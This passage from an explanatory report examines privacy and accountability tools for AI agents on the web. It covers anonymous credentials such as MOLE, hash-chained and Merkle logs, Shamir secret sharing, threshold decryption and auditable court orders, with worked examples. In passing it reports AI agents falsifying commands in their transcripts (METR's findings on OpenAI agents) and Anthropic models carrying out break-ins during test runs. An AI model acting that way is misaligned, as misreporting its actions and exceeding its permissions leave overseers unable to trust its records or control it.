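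A determined attacker would collect endorsements. Schlesinger and colleagues put his total access at X × E, where X is the number of requests he can make before losing a credential and E is the number of endorsements he has. If the refund fraudster can place ten false orders per credential and has 30 endorsements, he can place 300 false orders. The blog post *The open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (ai.rud.is, 2026) predicts that people will farm tokens to get around the limits. It warns that the obvious remedy, tying tokens to approved hardware, would let device makers decide who may use the web.

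The same post lists legitimate visitors who may have no anchor, including archives, security researchers and people using the anonymity network Tor. Mozilla says a site could still offer them a CAPTCHA or an account. This is weak reassurance, because Mozilla also says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than humans.

The scheme's privacy depends on how many people use it. If a moderator trusts only one anchor, as could easily happen when a site accepts agents from a single operator, it learns who vouched for each visitor. Network addresses and timing can also undo the protection. For example, a CDN could still link Nora's visits by her rented machine's address, even if her credential doesn't identify her.

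MOLE is at an early stage. The July 2026 draft is the work of individuals, has no formal standing at the IETF and expires on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The section on how moderators would discover which anchors vouch for abusers has not been written. The IETF has set up a mailing list for the project, but the list is not a working group with a mandate to produce a standard. In a separate draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose that sites authorise and limit web agents without tying a request to a specific sender.

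### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

According to Cloudflare, a system for controlling access to the web can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of the three. The ordinary web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return under a new name. Logging in through an account at another company adds accountability but reveals who the visitor is. Cloudflare thinks that no widely deployed system achieves both anonymity and accountability for the same party, and that combining them probably requires common rules and someone to enforce them.

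Cloudflare offers the trilemma as a rule of thumb, without a proof, and whether it holds depends on what "accountable" means. In a weak sense, users are accountable if they lose access for misbehaving. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, come close to combining this kind of accountability with anonymity. The system limits how many tokens a user receives and keeps the user's visits unlinkable, but it depends on Apple's control of the device. This fits the trilemma, because the system is not decentralised.

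MOLE attempts to provide all three properties. Many anchors could vouch for users, each moderator would choose which anchors to trust, and a user could lose access without losing anonymity. The formula X × E shows the remaining tension. Each additional anchor makes the system less dependent on a few companies but also gives an attacker another possible endorsement. Moderators can respond by trusting fewer anchors or allowing less activity per credential, which also restricts honest newcomers. In this weak sense the trilemma is a matter of degree, and a good design could provide a useful amount of each property.

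Accountability in a stronger sense requires that someone can later find out who caused a harm. MOLE cannot provide this because it is designed to prevent anchors and moderators from identifying a user, even when they work together. A different design could put the user's encrypted name in each credential and give one authority the key. Users would then be anonymous until that authority opened a credential, but every site and user would depend on that authority. The trilemma therefore holds up well when the goal is to trace a criminal.

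### Tamper-evident logs

An investigator who does get access to a log needs to know that nobody has rewritten it. A tamper-evident log gives every entry a hash that covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here h(i) is the hash of entry i, and H is the function that computes it. Because each hash depends on the one before, a change to any entry alters every hash after it.

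In a simplified example, H multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The initial hash is zero. The entries are the amounts of four orders, and someone later changes the £30 order to £3.

| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Changed amount | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £12 | 12 | £12 | 12 |
| 2 | £30 | 53 | £3 | 26 |
| 3 | £45 | 90 | £45 | 14 |
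| 4 | £8 | 35 | £8 | 51 |

Anyone who kept the final hash, 35, can recompute the chain and discover the change. But with this simple function, the forger could restore 35 by also changing the last order to £89. Nobody knows how to restore a hash this way with the functions real systems use, such as SHA-256.

Someone who alters a hash-chained log can still recompute the whole chain and present it as the original. The log's owner therefore has to give the latest hash to an outsider regularly. If a compute provider sends it to an auditor every hour, staff can secretly rewrite only the entries added since the last hash was sent. The auditor doesn't need to see the log, and a hash reveals almost nothing about the entries if each one includes some random data.

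A related structure, the Merkle tree, combines hashes in pairs until a single hash covers the entire log. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a given entry was included. A CDN could give a prosecutor the 60 suspicious orders and prove that they came from its original records, without showing anyone else's orders.

Neither structure can prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it. METR found falsified commands in some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts, and a hash chain would have preserved those commands unchanged. The log's owner can also leave out an event from the start, and investigators might notice only by comparing the log with another company's records.

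### Splitting a log key among five bodies

Encryption protects stored logs from thieves, but whoever holds the key can still read them. Threshold decryption splits the key among independent bodies, so that opening a log requires, say, three of five to cooperate. The five could be a court, a data protection authority, a national cybersecurity agency, a civil liberties group and a body in another country.

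The usual method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. Someone hides it in a formula with two randomly chosen numbers, here 3 and 2, and keeps only the remainder after division by 11:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (modulo 11)

The first body receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on:

| Body | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

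The key is f(0), the value of the formula at zero. Three points determine a formula of this kind, just as two points determine a straight line, so any three bodies can work out the key. The first three multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1. These weights depend only on which bodies take part. The first weight, for example, is (0−2)(0−3) ÷ ((1−2)(1−3)) = 6 ÷ 2 = 3. The result is

3·1 − 3·10 + 1·1 = −26

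which is 7 modulo 11, because −26 + 33 = 7.

Two bodies learn nothing about the key by combining their shares. If the first two combine theirs, the key could still be any number from 0 to 10, depending on the third share. A third share of 5 would make the key 0, and a third share of 9 would make it 4.

If the bodies put the key together, whoever did the calculation could keep a copy and open every log. In threshold decryption, each body instead applies its share of the key to one encrypted log and returns a partial result. Three partial results open that log, and the key never exists in one place. The five bodies can also generate their shares jointly, so that nobody knows the key at the start either.

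Requiring more bodies to approve opening a log makes abuse less likely, but it also makes the log harder to open quickly in an emergency. In this invented example, five bodies act independently. Each has an 80 percent chance of responding within an hour at night and a 10 percent chance of agreeing to open a log improperly.

| Bodies required | Chance of opening the log within an hour | Chance of improper access |
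|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

Letting any three of five bodies open a log together gives less protection than it appears to, because real bodies would not be independent. A government could pass one law that compels all the bodies in its country, or appoint friendly directors to three of them. Placing the bodies in several countries makes coercion harder, though they might then disagree about whether an offence is serious enough to justify opening a log. Collusion is hard to discover, because three bodies can open a copied log without leaving any sign on it.

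The delay matters less if stopping the agent doesn't require reading the log. A compute provider can suspend a machine immediately and let the five bodies decide the next morning who may see its disk. People who can act alone should therefore keep the authority to stop an agent, even if reading its records requires joint approval.

A less obvious drawback of sealed logs is that they make harm harder to detect. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by searching its stored test runs on its own initiative. If it had needed three outside bodies to open each run, it might never have looked. A company can check activity before encrypting it, but this misses harms that become visible only weeks later, such as the false refund claims.

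### Auditable court orders and abuse-resistant access

The access procedure for agent logs relies on prosecutors and judges. Someone also has to check their work, much of which is secret while an investigation continues. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that would let the public check secret surveillance orders in American federal courts without learning whom they concern.

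When a judge issues an order, the court posts a commitment to a public ledger, which hides the order's contents but prevents the judge from changing them later. The investigators and the company also post commitments when they request and hand over data. Zero-knowledge proofs show that these steps are consistent, for example that the investigators requested only what the order allowed. The courts can also compile statistics, such as the number of orders of a certain type, using a method that reveals only the totals. Frankle and colleagues built a prototype and found it fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

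Such a ledger would have been useful against the FBI's "exigent" letters to telephone companies. If the companies had posted each disclosure, auditors could have counted the ones without a matching subpoena. But the system cannot force anyone to use it, so if a company quietly helped an agency and posted nothing, auditors would find no discrepancy in the ledger.

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) proposes designs in which investigators can read encrypted data only after information about the warrant has appeared on a public ledger. Someone who stole the investigators' keys could not use them secretly, and everyone could see a sudden rise in warrants.

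The paper presents one design for data that people encrypt after a warrant takes effect, and another for older data. The first uses fairly standard cryptography. In the refund fraud, investigators could use it to open records from the day of the warrant onwards, which helps if the agents are still placing orders. But investigators mostly want earlier records. The design for those needs a very strong form of encryption that can check by itself whether a warrant is on the ledger, and nobody has made such encryption practical.

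The five bodies could provide a rough substitute by each refusing to return its partial result until it had seen the judge's commitment on the ledger. The public would have to trust that no three of them would break this rule, whereas Green and colleagues wanted to enforce it mathematically.

### How far "Keys Under Doormats" applies to logs

Many security experts oppose giving investigators any special access to encrypted data. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson and 13 other specialists, responded to governments that wanted a way into encrypted phones and messages. One of these specialists, Matthew Green, later co-authored the abuse-resistant access designs, and another, Daniel Weitzner, co-authored the court-order system.

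"Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper, gives three main technical reasons against guaranteeing investigators access to encrypted messages. Secure messaging services delete encryption keys soon after use so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages, and guaranteed access would force them to keep a way to decrypt those messages. It would also make systems more complex, and complex systems have more flaws. Finally, the access keys would attract the most capable attackers. Intruders exploited similar access in 2004 and 2005, when they used wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

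The argument about deleted keys is much weaker for a CDN's or card issuer's ordinary logs. In an encrypted conversation, only the participants can read the messages, so special access adds a reader. But a card issuer can already read its own records, so encrypting the older ones and giving the key to five bodies would reduce the number of people who could open them.

Complexity and theft remain serious problems. Five bodies would need secure equipment, staff on call and a way to replace lost shares, and a flaw in the software they all used could expose every company's logs at once. The Salt Typhoon break-ins showed that capable attackers can reach systems built for investigators. *Keys Under Doormats* also raised the question of which governments would get access to a service with users in many countries, and the same question applies to choosing the five bodies.

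The original argument applies almost in full when a law requires records that nobody would otherwise keep. If Nora's agent reads her encrypted messages to answer them, a compulsory log of its activity would contain the text that the encryption was meant to protect. If the agent runs entirely on her laptop, requiring it to store its prompts under a key that outsiders could use would give them access to a private device. Threshold decryption is therefore a reasonable way to protect records that companies already need, but it is a poor reason to collect more.

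### What each technique hides and which step of a halt it weakens

| Technique | What it hides | From whom | Step of a halt it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass and ARC | Which user made a request, and which requests belong together | Websites, CDNs and issuers | Attribution; reaching every copy, because a site cannot cancel what the user has left |
| ACT | The same, plus the user's balance | Websites, CDNs and issuers | Attribution; a site can still stop the credential |
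| MOLE | The same, plus which organisation vouched for the user | Websites, moderators and anchors | Attribution, including finding an operator to contact |
| Hash chain | Nothing by itself | Nobody | None; it makes evidence for attribution more reliable |
| Merkle tree with selected entries | All entries outside the request | Investigators | Attribution, if the request is too narrow |
| Threshold decryption | The contents of stored logs | The company, thieves and any two of the five bodies | Detection of slow harms; attribution; acting in time, if a halt depends on reading the log |
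| Commitments to court orders | The target and details of an investigation | The public | None directly |
| Abuse-resistant access | Data for which no warrant is on the ledger | Investigators and thieves | Attribution of past actions, since the design for older data is not practical |
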